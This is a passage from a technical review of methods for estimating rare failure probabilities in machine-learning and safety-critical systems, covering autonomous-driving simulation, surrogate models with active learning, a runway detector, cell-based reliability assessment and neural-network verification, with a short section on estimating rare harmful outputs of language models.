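On a simulated two-lane motorway, their method took 91,000 runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million for plain simulation, about 2,100 times as many. The ratio was similar at a roundabout and fell to about 940 for 25-kilometre journeys. For the motorway, they also ran 234 million plain simulations as a check. The crash rate, mix of crash types and impact speeds from the two methods agreed within the precision of the tests. However, the plain simulations contained only about 37 crashes, at a rate of $1.58\times10^{-7}$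 per run, so the frequencies of rare crash types could still differ considerably between the two methods.

In one variant of the training, the network learned only from traffic that it controlled itself. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The network cannot learn that a manoeuvre causes crashes if it never tries it, and the training can even reward it for avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate. This is the two-region example in a realistic setting. The researchers corrected the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, unchanging rule that tried a dangerous move 1% of the time. They could recognise the error because they had plain simulations to compare against, which testers of a much safer car would not have.

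Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one and 117 on the other, where ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million. But they had simplified the traffic models to make the tests practical, and they expected to need about 10,000 laps with the full models. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests covered its driving decisions but not its ability to see other cars. The tests therefore left out the most important source of failures for a machine-learning component that recognises objects.

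We can't rank the methods by these speed-ups because the failures were not equally rare. Sinha and colleagues calculate that the gain over plain Monte Carlo is proportional to $1/(p\ln^2 p)$, where $p$ is the failure probability. By that formula, the possible gain at Feng's crash rate is about 220 times as large as at OpenPilot's failure rate. Errors in the simulator and the traffic model also affect all the results.

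### Rare outputs of language models

Recent work has applied the same ideas to language models, which some organisations now use in infrastructure and medicine. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability that small models would produce particular words, which ranged from once in 100,000 to once in a billion random inputs. With about 65,000 runs per word, the best importance-sampling method for their largest model was typically wrong by a factor of five, compared with 14 for guessing the same probability for every word. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request in a small test was to produce a harmful answer. They then fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities on a suitable scale and extended it to forecast the highest probability among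 as many as 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Both methods can indicate roughly how rare a failure is, but a safety target usually needs more precision.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a fixed request. They sample many answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, made by adjusting its internal values, and weight those answers by how likely the original model was to give them. They use the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the adjustment. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals and a second model to judge which answers are harmful, whose mistakes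 carry over into the estimate.

Some of the estimates are far too low to confirm with 10,000 answers. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was $5\times10^{-12}$. Rewording the request raised it to $1.5\times10^{-3}$, 300 million times higher. The failure probability in use therefore depends mostly on how people phrase their requests, and even a very precise estimate for one wording is of little help in predicting it.

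## Surrogate models and active learning

Subset simulation and importance sampling typically take 1,000 to 10,000 runs, as Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021) point out in *Active learning for structural reliability*. That is too many if each run takes hours or uses a real vehicle. A surrogate model is a fast statistical approximation of the simulation. Engineers fit it to a few dozen or a few hundred runs and use it to predict the results of millions of others. Active learning also uses the surrogate to choose each new run, selecting the one that should most improve the estimate of the failure probability.

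Most of these methods come from structural engineering. The limit-state function $g$ of a steel tower, for example, usually changes smoothly with the wind load and the thickness of the bars. When a system includes a neural network, a small change in the input can turn a comfortable margin into a failure. This difference causes much of the difficulty in applying surrogates to machine learning systems.

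### Predicting untested inputs

The most common surrogate is a Gaussian process, also called Kriging. It assumes that similar inputs have similar values of $g$, and gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every input $x$.

For example, let $g$ be a car's safety margin in metres when it brakes for a pedestrian, and suppose that before any tests the engineers' best guess is 0, with a standard deviation of 5. They then run one simulation and find a margin of 4 metres. For an untested input whose correlation with the tested one is $r$, the prediction is $4r$ and the standard deviation is $5\sqrt{1-r^2}$. If the untested situation is very similar, with $r=0.9$, the prediction is 3.6 metres and the standard deviation is 2.2. If it is very different, with $r=0.1$, the prediction is 0.4 metres and the standard deviation is 5.0, so the engineers have learned almost nothing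 about it from the test.

With several tests and an initial guess of zero, the formulas are

$$\mu(x)=k(x)^{T}K^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=s^2-k(x)^{T}K^{-1}k(x).$$

Here $y$ lists the test results, $K$ contains the covariances between the tested inputs, $k(x)$ contains those between $x$ and each tested input, and $s$ is the standard deviation before any tests. The software usually uses the same results to estimate how quickly the correlation falls with distance.

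### The algorithm

1. Choose a small first set of tests, spread evenly over the range of the inputs. Moustapha and colleagues used ten tests, or twice the number of inputs if that was more.
2. Run the tests and fit a Gaussian process to the values of $g$.
3. Draw a large number of inputs from the operational profile, perhaps a million, and predict $g$ for each. The share with $\mu(x)\le0$ is the estimated failure probability.
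4. Stop if the estimate is good enough.
5. Otherwise, score the candidate inputs with a learning function, a formula for how useful a test of each would be. Run the real simulation on the best candidate, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The best-known version is AK-MCS (active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation), which dates from 2011. It saves runs because the failure probability depends only on the sign of $g$. The surrogate has to be accurate near the boundary between safe and dangerous inputs, but it doesn't matter whether a car stops with 20 metres to spare or 25.

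Plain random sampling can work poorly in step 3 when failures are very rare. If the failure probability is $10^{-7}$, there is a 90% chance that none of a million candidates fails, and there may then be no candidates near the boundary to choose from. Running subset simulation on the surrogate and taking the candidates from its later stages solves this problem. It adds little computation, since each surrogate prediction takes almost none. Moustapha and colleagues used 100,000 predictions per stage.

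### Choosing the next test

AK-MCS scores each candidate by

$$U(x)=\frac{|\mu(x)|}{\sigma(x)},$$

and picks the one with the lowest value. If the Gaussian process is right, the chance that $\mu(x)$ has the wrong sign is $\Phi(-U)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. An input with a predicted margin of 0.3 metres and a standard deviation of 0.6 has a $U$ of 0.5 and a 31% chance of being on the wrong side of the boundary. An input with a predicted margin of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a $U$ of 4 and a chance of 0.003%, so a test there would be wasted.

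An older rule, expected feasibility, looks at how close $g(x)$ is likely to be to zero. It calculates the average of $2\sigma-|g(x)|$ over the possible values of $g(x)$, counting negative values as zero, and picks the candidate with the highest score. The two rules can disagree:

| Predicted margin | Standard deviation | $U$ | Chance of wrong sign | Expected feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.6 m | 0.5 | 31% | 0.68 |
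| 1.5 m | 2 m | 0.75 | 23% | 2.08 |
| 2 m | 0.5 m | 4 | 0.003% | 0.004 |

$U$ selects the first candidate, and expected feasibility selects the second. $U$ depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so it tends to select inputs close to a boundary that the surrogate has already found. For a given ratio, expected feasibility grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so it selects more tests in less explored areas.

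Neither rule accounts for how often an input occurs in use or how much testing it would reveal about other inputs. Stepwise uncertainty reduction accounts for both. For each candidate, it updates the surrogate with each result the test might give and calculates how much uncertainty about the failure probability would remain on average. The candidate with the lowest average is tested next. A test that would settle the sign of $g$ for a thousand common situations therefore ranks above one that would settle a single rare case, even if the rare case has a lower $U$.

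*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (Moran and Morato, 2025) compares rules that score each candidate test separately with a rule that looks ahead. The look-ahead rule took three hours to reach a total of 200 tests, while the simpler rules took about 25 to 30 minutes. The difference is about 47 seconds per chosen test. When each test is an hour-long simulation, the look-ahead rule saves time overall if it avoids at least three of them, but when each simulation takes a second, the extra computing is not worthwhile.

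Moran and Morato also found that the performance of the usual rules varied from problem to problem. They propose monitoring how much the estimated failure probability changes after each test. While the estimate is changing a lot, their rule favours inputs whose predictions have a high standard deviation. Once the estimate settles, the rule moves to inputs near the predicted boundary. The rule reached every accuracy target they set within the allotted number of tests.

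### When to stop

AK-MCS originally stopped when every candidate had a $U$ above 2, meaning at most a 2.3% chance of the wrong sign. One doubtful candidate among a million is enough to prolong such a search, and Moustapha and colleagues describe the rule as extremely conservative. They tested three alternatives, all of which use the reliability index $\beta$:

| Rule | Stop when | Main weakness |
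|---|---|---|
| Bounds | $\beta$ from $\mu-2\sigma$ and $\beta$ from $\mu+2\sigma$ differ by at most 1% of $\beta$, three times in a row | Slow with many inputs, because $\sigma$ hardly shrinks |
| Stability | $\beta$ changes by at most 0.5%, three times in a row | Can stop too early |
| Combined | Both conditions hold, twice in a row | Needs more tests than stability alone |

Small percentage changes in $\beta$ correspond to much larger percentage changes in the failure probability. At a failure probability of one in a million, $\beta$ is 4.75, and changing it by 0.5% changes the failure probability by about 12%. If the bounds on $\beta$ differ by 1%, the corresponding failure probabilities differ by about a quarter. That is accurate enough for most purposes, provided the surrogate's standard deviations are right.

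A more serious problem is that the stability rule can stop the tests before they have reached every failure region. As with importance sampling, an estimate that misses one of two equally likely regions can settle at half the true value, and the tests then stop because the estimate is no longer changing.

### Thirty-nine strategies on twenty problems

Moustapha and colleagues compared 39 strategies built from three kinds of surrogate, three sampling methods, three learning functions and the three stopping rules. They applied each strategy to 20 problems with between 2 and 100 inputs and failure probabilities from 3% down to about one in ten million. They repeated almost every case 15 times and also ran two methods without surrogates for comparison, solving about 12,300 reliability problems in total. A strategy could add at most 120 tests to the initial set for a problem with two inputs, and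 at most 1,100 for the problem with 100 inputs.

No strategy was best on every problem. The most accurate strategy overall combined subset simulation, $U$, the combined stopping rule and PC-Kriging, a surrogate that uses a polynomial for the broad trend and a Gaussian process for local detail. The most efficient strategy also used PC-Kriging and subset simulation, but with expected feasibility and the stability rule. In 69% of cases, it needed less than twice as many tests as the best strategy for that problem. Ordinary Gaussian processes, the most popular choice in the literature, did noticeably worse on problems with 20 or more inputs.

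In a competition organised by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, the accurate combination was both the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of 27 problems. The nine groups taking part could submit inputs to a server and see the results but not the formulas.

Two details limit how far these results apply to machine learning. When the researchers ranked the strategies by number of tests, they accepted any $\beta$ within 5% of the true value. If the true failure probability is one in a million, an error of that size can make the estimate wrong by a factor of three. They also report that surrogates were never the main reason a strategy failed, but none of their 20 problems contained a neural network. Eighteen were mathematical formulas, and the other two were computer models of a steel tower.

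### A runway detector that passes or fails

Many tests of machine-learning components give no margin, because the network either finds the object or misses it. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) adapt active learning to such results. They record a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, move both values slightly inwards so that their log-odds are finite, and fit a Gaussian process to the log-odds. Converting this surrogate's predictions back from log-odds gives each input a predicted failure probability $\hat f(x)$ between 0 and 1.

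Each round adds three tests, chosen in different ways.

The first explores by going to the input with the highest value of $\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/t}$, where $p(x)$ is the operational profile's density and $t$ is the round number. (The paper's exponent contains another constant, taken as 1 here.) The exponent makes the search concentrate on common inputs at first and spread out later. An input 1,000 times rarer than another gets a thousandth of the other's weight in round 1, half in round 10 and 93% in round 100.

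The second refines the boundary. It uses the same weighting but replaces $\sigma(x)$ with

$$\hat f(x)\bigl(1-\hat f(x)\bigr)+0.1\,\sigma(x).$$

The first term is largest, at 0.25, where the surrogate's predicted probability of failure is 50%, and falls to 0.09 where that probability is 90%.

The third draws an input at random from the predicted failure region, favouring inputs that are common in use. This refines the estimate where it matters most and gives the developers realistic failures to study.

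After the last round, Moss and colleagues divide the input space into a 500-by-500 grid and add up the profile's probability over the points where the surrogate predicts failure.

They tested the contribution of each rule on an artificial problem with two square failure regions, using 90 tests and five repetitions:

| Rules used | Average error in the failure probability | Share of tests that failed |
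|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 94% | 41% |
| Failure sampling only | 22% | 71% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% |

Boundary refinement alone did badly because it can concentrate on one region and miss the other. Exploration alone was almost as accurate as all three rules together, so the main benefit of combining them here was finding about seven times as many failures.

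The real case was a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. It came from a project to certify an autonomous cargo aircraft by Xwing, which paid for the research. The researchers generated images in the flight simulator X-Plane, varying the approach angle, which averaged 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the distance to the runway, which ranged up to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely. A failure was an image in which the network missed the runway.

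They ran 999 tests in 333 rounds, and 571 were failures. The estimated failure probability was $5.8\times10^{-3}$, or about one image in 170, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 tests. Plain Monte Carlo simulation with 999 runs would have found about six failures, giving a relative error of about 41%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 17,000 runs.

The true failure probability is unknown, so nobody knows how accurate the estimate is. The estimate is also for a single image. An aircraft takes many similar images during an approach, so the estimate is a poor guide to the chance that the network misses the runway throughout a landing. The researchers left other conditions, such as weather and time of day, out of the calculation, and they stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed profile. For example, if the network failed at every angle above 4.5 degrees, a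 standard deviation of 0.5 degrees would put 0.13% of approaches in that range, while 0.6 degrees would put 0.62% there, almost five times as many. With the surrogate, they can at least recalculate the estimate for a new profile without running more tests.

Moss and colleagues reported that the method was already supplementing the conventional procedures for airborne software in the aircraft's certification work with the US Federal Aviation Administration. That seems the right role for it, because a map of where the detector fails is useful to its developers even if the estimated failure probability is somewhat wrong.

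### Which experiment would change the answer most?

All the methods so far choose among runs of one simulator. In practice, a team can also measure a brake in the laboratory or collect data on the road, and it has to decide which is worth the money. In *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, Agrell and Dahl (2020) handle these choices as one problem. They separate chance variation from lack of knowledge and treat the failure probability itself as uncertain. They then value each possible experiment by how much it would reduce this uncertainty on average.

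Take a car whose safety margin in an emergency varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 metres. (The figures are invented.) The engineers believe that the average margin is 16 metres, but because they have not measured the brakes well, 14 and 18 are equally likely:

| Average margin | Reliability index | Failure probability per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 3.5 | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ |
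| 16 m | 4.0 | $3.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| 18 m | 4.5 | $3.4\times10^{-6}$ |

The mean of the three failure probabilities is $8.9\times10^{-5}$, almost three times the middle value, because the worst case contributes most of the total. Varying the standard deviation from 3.9 to 4.1 metres, around the assumed 4, changes the failure probability at an average margin of 16 metres only from $2.0\times10^{-5}$ to $4.8\times10^{-5}$. The next experiment should therefore measure the brakes, because a thousand more simulations with the same assumed brakes would not reduce the main uncertainty.

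The mean failure probability meets the target of $10^{-4}$, but there is a one-in-three chance that the car fails more than twice as often as allowed. Agrell and Dahl note that engineers would typically look at a high percentile of the uncertain failure probability for this reason. Underestimating the failure probability puts a dangerous car on the road, which is much worse than spending money on tests or design changes that weren't needed. The simplest cost calculation for a target likewise favoured erring on the strict side. The team should therefore prioritise experiments that could reveal an unexpectedly high failure probability.

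Finding the best sequence of experiments means considering every possible result of every experiment and every decision that could follow. That is usually too much to compute, so Agrell and Dahl look only one step ahead. This can produce a poor plan when two experiments are useful only together, such as a camera test and the road survey needed to interpret it.

They also fit separate surrogates to parts of a system. Suppose the margin depends on a detection distance with four inputs and a braking distance with three. At ten values per input, a surrogate for the whole margin has to cover ten million combinations, while separate surrogates for the two distances have to cover only 10,000 and 1,000. Active learning tests only a tiny fraction of the combinations in either case, but it still needs fewer tests when there are fewer inputs. The company can also reuse the braking surrogate when it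 changes the camera.

### Noisy tests

Some tests give different results when repeated with identical settings. Measurements on a real vehicle contain errors, and *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (Pires, Moustapha and colleagues, 2024) lists crash simulations and airflow calculations among the computer models that behave similarly. Even noise that averages zero generally makes the failure probability look too high.

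Their example has a resistance $R$ and a demand $S$, both normally distributed, and fails when $S$ is at least as large as $R$. Let $d$ be the difference between their averages, $a$ and $b$ their standard deviations, and $c$ the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is normal and independent, the apparent reliability index is

$$\beta_{\text{noisy}}=\frac{d}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+c^2}},$$

and setting $c$ to zero gives the true one, which is higher. Let $R$ be the distance available for braking and $S$ the distance the car needs. If their averages differ by 12 metres and their standard deviations are 2.4 and 1.8 metres, the true $\beta$ is 4 and the failure probability is $3.2\times10^{-5}$. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2.25 metres lowers $\beta$ to 3.2 and raises the apparent failure probability to $6.9\times10^{-4}$, about 22 times too high. More runs don't help, because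 Monte Carlo simulation, subset simulation and importance sampling all converge to the wrong value.

As a remedy, Pires and colleagues use a Gaussian process that allows for noise. It adds the noise variance to the diagonal of $K$, so its predictions no longer pass exactly through the results. In the example with one test result of 4 metres, noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres would reduce the prediction at the tested input to 3.4 metres and leave a standard deviation of 1.9 metres. With more tests, errors at neighbouring inputs average out. Repeating every test and taking the mean would also work, but halving the noise that way takes four times as many tests.

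Engineers have to know where noise comes from before they remove it. If the 2.25 metres in the braking example come from the measuring equipment, the lower failure probability is right. But if they come from differences in road surface that the test description leaves out, real cars will experience them too, and the higher probability, $6.9\times10^{-4}$, is right. Removing the variation would then make the car look 22 times safer than it is. This mistake is easy to make with a camera system, because two images with the same description can differ in ways that determine whether the network fails.

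One version of Moss and colleagues' method keeps such randomness. It estimates the failure probability by weighting the real passes and failures, as in importance sampling, instead of relying on the surrogate. In a test problem with a failure probability of about $4\times10^{-4}$, roughly 9% of its runs failed.

### Using the same runs twice

Surrogates can also help engineers choose the distribution for importance sampling. Engineers usually use some of their runs to fit a surrogate, find the failure region with it, and use the remaining runs for importance sampling there. The runs from the first stage contribute little to the final estimate, since most of them are not failures.

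Renganathan and Booth (2026) combine the stages in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. After each batch of five runs, they fit a Gaussian process and calculate the probability $\pi(x)$ that each input fails. The next batch comes mostly from a distribution close to

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,\pi(x)^{0.97}.$$

If the surrogate were perfect, $\pi(x)$ would be 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, and $q$ would be the ideal sampling distribution. A shrinking share of each batch comes from the unmodified profile so that sampling can still find unknown failure regions. Every run improves both the surrogate and the sampling distribution.

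| Problem | Inputs | Failure probability | Runs until the estimate was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with four failure regions | 2 | $2.0\times10^{-3}$ | about 100 |
| Same formula, stricter limit | 2 | $9.1\times10^{-5}$ | about 200 |
| Bending beam | 4 | $3.5\times10^{-4}$ | about 75 |
| Twisted shaft | 5 | $4.7\times10^{-6}$ | under 100 |

For the shaft, plain Monte Carlo simulation would need about 21 million runs to reach an error of 10%. On the formula, two-stage methods with the same total budget gave inaccurate estimates no matter how the researchers divided it.

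The final estimate has two parts. The first is the surrogate's own failure probability, calculated from a huge number of fast predictions. The second is meant to correct the surrogate's mistakes by comparing its predictions with the real runs, adding a weight for each missed failure and subtracting a weight for each false alarm. In Renganathan and Booth's formula, however, the surrogate has already been fitted to those same runs. A Gaussian process without a noise term reproduces all its training results exactly, so there are no mistakes to find and the correction is zero. The estimate is then only as accurate as the surrogate, and the paper's argument that it is unbiased doesn't hold. One remedy, which needs no extra runs, is to compare each new batch with predictions made before the surrogate was fitted to that batch.

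### Where surrogates go wrong

With many inputs, almost every untested situation is far from every tested one, so the standard deviation stays high everywhere. The problem with 100 inputs was among the hardest in the benchmark. Moustapha and colleagues recommend polynomial surrogates instead of ordinary Gaussian processes for problems with 20 to 100 inputs, and they exclude problems with several hundred inputs from the study. The time to fit a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests take 1,000 times as long to fit.

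This rules out fitting a Gaussian process directly to camera images. Even in black and white, an image of 752 by 480 pixels has 360,960 inputs. Moss and colleagues instead described each image with two numbers, angle and distance, and had the simulator generate the rest. The surrogate therefore can't account for anything those numbers omit. If the runway markings were worn or the sun were low, the same angle and distance could give a different result. Each such factor can become another input, but then the surrogate needs more tests. The 500-by-500 grid also becomes impractical, because with six inputs at the same resolution it would have about $1.6\times10^{16}$ points.

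Separate failure regions are also difficult because a learning function such as $U$ relies on the surrogate's current predictions. If the first tests make a distant region look safe, no later test may go there. One of the benchmark's hardest problems had only two inputs but four separate failure regions, with a total probability of $7.8\times10^{-7}$. Exploration can find the missed regions. In Renganathan and Booth's first example, the five initial tests missed three of the four regions, and their method had found all four by the 45th run.

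The method is certain to find every failure region only in the long run. They also claim that it cannot miss one, because it never quite stops drawing from the unmodified profile, but the share of these exploratory draws starts at 30% and falls as a power of the number of rounds. If it falls as the inverse square root, 100 rounds of five runs include about 28 exploratory draws. The chance that any of these hits a region with a probability of $10^{-5}$ is about 0.03%. The method will usually find such a region only if $g$ falls gradually towards it, or if the surrogate remains uncertain there.

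Abrupt boundaries violate the assumption that similar inputs have similar results. Suppose a car stops with 15 metres to spare until the pedestrian's coat becomes slightly too dark for the detector, and then doesn't brake at all. A smooth surrogate will predict a gradual change instead of a sudden drop, and may predict a safe margin for inputs just beyond the boundary. Modelling only pass or fail, as Moss and colleagues do, avoids having to predict the size of the drop, but a pass or fail carries less information than a margin. If $g$ is a straight line in one input, two measurements of $g$ locate the boundary exactly. With pass/fail results, each test can at best halve the interval that contains the boundary, so locating it to within a thousandth of the range takes ten tests. Another option is to use a correlation that falls off more sharply with distance. The surrogate can then follow sudden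 changes, but each test provides less information about the surrounding inputs.

Overconfidence is the most dangerous fault in a surrogate, because both the choice of tests and the decision to stop depend on $\sigma(x)$. In the example with one test, an input with a correlation of 0.9 had a predicted margin of 3.6 metres and a standard deviation of 2.2. Its $U$ is 1.7, so there is a 5% chance that it is a failure. If the software had estimated the correlation at 0.99, the prediction would be 4.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.7. $U$ would rise to 5.6 and the chance of failure would fall to one in 100 million, so the same single test would seem to be enough. Such an error is quite possible when there are few tests and all of them are in a region where $g$ changes slowly.

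Some checks of the surrogate take little extra work. Engineers can refit it with a shorter correlation distance and see whether the estimated failure probability changes, which requires no new tests. They can also predict each new result before running the test and count how often the result falls within two standard deviations of the prediction, which should happen about 95% of the time. However, these tests cluster near the predicted failure boundary, so accurate predictions there are weak evidence of accuracy in the rest of the input space.

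Checking the surrogate over the whole input space requires fresh inputs from the operational profile. If it predicts the right outcome for all of 3,000 such inputs, the engineers can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than one input in 1,000. That is reassuring when the target is one in 100, but when the target is one in a million, the failures it misses could still be a thousand times as common as the target allows.

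## Verifying a neural network across its operating conditions

A network can pass on one image and fail on a nearly identical one, so testers learn little about similar images from a single test. They can learn more from each image by finding out what share of its neighbourhood the network gets wrong, where the neighbourhood is all the images that differ only slightly from the original. They can do this by random sampling or by mathematical proof.

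### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, turned this idea into a method for estimating a classifier's failure probability. They divide the possible inputs into small cells. If $u_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of that cell that the network misclassifies, then

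$$P_f=\sum_i u_i\,\lambda_i.$$

Here is an invented example with three cells:

| Cell | Share of use | Share misclassified | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| B | 9% | 0.2% | 0.018% |
| C | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.077% |

Cell C accounts for 1% of use but about two thirds of failures. An unweighted average of the three misclassification rates would be 1.7%, more than 20 times the average weighted by use.

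Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge posed by the rail company Siemens Mobility. A network has to sort points in a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. **Choose the cell size.** Every cell should be small enough to contain only one correct answer. The smallest distance between recorded points of different classes led them to a cell width of 0.004, which gives 62,500 cells.
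2. **Estimate how often use falls in each cell.** They place a smooth bump on every recorded point and add the bumps up, a technique called kernel density estimation. The height of the total at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, is $u_i$.
3. **Estimate the misclassified share.** They draw random inputs from the cell and count the wrong answers. Recorded points in the cell supply the correct answer. If these points disagree, the whole cell counts as failing. If the cell is empty, the network's own majority answer counts as correct.
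4. **Add the products** and combine the uncertainties into an upper confidence limit.

The estimated failure probability was 0.49%, compared with an unweighted average of 0.30%, because the failures were concentrated where data points were common.

The rule for empty cells is a serious weakness. Suppose cell C contains no recorded data and the network is wrong on 95% of it. The majority answer is then wrong, so the method records a misclassified share of 5%, as in the table. The true total would be 0.98%, almost 13 times the estimate. This may partly explain why the network's error rate on ordinary test points was 1.8%, well above 0.49%. If the test points represented actual use, the network's error rate on them would be an unbiased estimate of the failure probability.

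The confidence limits also look too narrow. The reported 97.5% limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the reported variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give 0.88%. The reported limit is right only if the variance column actually contains standard deviations.

### From points to images

Cells are impractical for images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, and estimate the operational profile from those numbers. They turn the compressed points back into images, draw a small region around each image, and examine a random sample of the regions. They use multilevel splitting within each sampled region because wrong answers there can be extremely rare.

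They tested this on two public image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For each, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it.

| Images | Training | Error on test images | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Digits | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.018% |
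| Photographs | Ordinary | 8.5% | 32% |
| Photographs | Adversarial | 16% | 9.7% |

For photographs, the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. The ordinary network is better on clean photographs but much worse when pixels change randomly by up to a tenth of the brightness range. Which network is safer depends on how much a real camera's images vary in this way. For digits, the estimate is one-fiftieth of the error on test images, so using it as a failure probability in a fault tree would be unwise. At 6.7 seconds per region, one processor would take about 47 hours to process the 25,000 regions for each photograph network.

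The method did better on a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, where its estimate agreed with the one from 100,000 plain Monte Carlo samples.

### An underwater vehicle and a ground vehicle

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to object detectors on two robots. The first is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. Its detector has to recognise six objects in a virtual wave tank, including a gas tank and the vehicle's docking cage. The researchers used a fault tree to trace how misclassifying an object could lead the vehicle to lose its safe distance from the equipment. They wanted to base the target on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but found that statistics on it were lacking.

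The second is a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. The table gives each detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false detections:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater, all objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Underwater, docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Ground, all signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| Ground, one-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |

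Dong and colleagues plot the estimated failure probabilities without listing them. Adversarial training lowered the estimate for the underwater vehicle even though it reduced precision. The loss of precision was much larger for the ground vehicle, and they warn that such training can make a detector less reliable. They removed images with more than one object before the underwater assessment, so it provides little evidence about cluttered scenes.

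They state seven assumptions:

1. Inputs with different correct answers are always some minimum distance apart, and the data are sufficient to estimate that distance.
2. The data represent actual use.
3. All inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
4. In every cell, the network does better than random guessing.
5. All inputs within a cell are equally likely.
6. The estimates for usage and misclassification are independent of one another.
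7. When testers examine only a sample of regions, the sampling causes most of the uncertainty.

They concede that the second often fails, because developers tend to collect equal numbers of each kind of object, and that the sixth is hard to justify. The fourth matters most for safety because it rules out regions where the network is nearly always wrong, which are the ones an assessor most needs to find.

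### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses proof instead of sampling. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region, for example that a network still recognises a stop sign if no pixel changes by more than 1%. It produces a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of time, no answer.

Most verifiers work by calculating bounds for each layer of the network from the bounds for the layer before. Take a toy network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

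$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=1.5-h_1-h_2.$$

A positive $y$ means "pedestrian", and the task is to prove that $y$ is positive for every $x$. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts $y$ between −0.5 and 1.5, and the proof fails. The true minimum is 0.5. The interval bound is lower because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1.

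Splitting the region solves the problem. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $h_2$ is zero and $y$ is at least 0.5, and the other half works the same way. Bounding each neuron by a straight line instead of a constant also solves it. Over the whole region, $h_1\le(1+x)/2$ and $h_2\le(1-x)/2$. The $x$ terms cancel in the sum, so $h_1+h_2\le1$ and $y\ge0.5$ without splitting.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines bounding and splitting on graphics processors, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tight bounds are valuable because they reduce the need for splitting, and a proof that splits on 30 neurons can have up to about a billion cases.

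A verifier can fail to prove that a region is free of errors even when sampling suggests that errors there are extremely rare. For the region around one handwritten digit, Dong and colleagues estimated that the network misclassified a fraction of $6\times10^{-19}$, but an older verifier, AI2, could not prove that the region was free of errors. A single misclassified image would make such a proof impossible, however unlikely that image is to occur in use.

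### From proofs to a failure probability

An assessor can turn proofs into a bound by counting everything unproved as a failure. If the verifier has proved the correct answer for a share $v_i$ of cell $i$, weighted by use, then

$$P_f\le\sum_i u_i\,(1-v_i).$$

Dong and colleagues suggest this for regions that a verifier can only partly cover. (Their text sets the failing share equal to the proved share, which must be a slip.) Suppose a verifier proves 99.9% of cell A, 95% of cell B and half of cell C:

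| Cell | Share of use | Unproved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.04% |

The bound is 13.5 times the estimated failure probability of 0.077%, but it doesn't depend on how many failures the testers happened to find.

Proofs can also reduce the number of tests needed, because all the failures are in the unproved 1.04% and testers need to sample only that part. About 7% of the tests then fail instead of 0.077%, so estimating the failure probability to within 10% takes about 1,250 tests instead of 130,000. The smaller number is enough only if the proofs are correct, the shares of use are right and the testers can draw inputs from the unproved part in realistic proportions.

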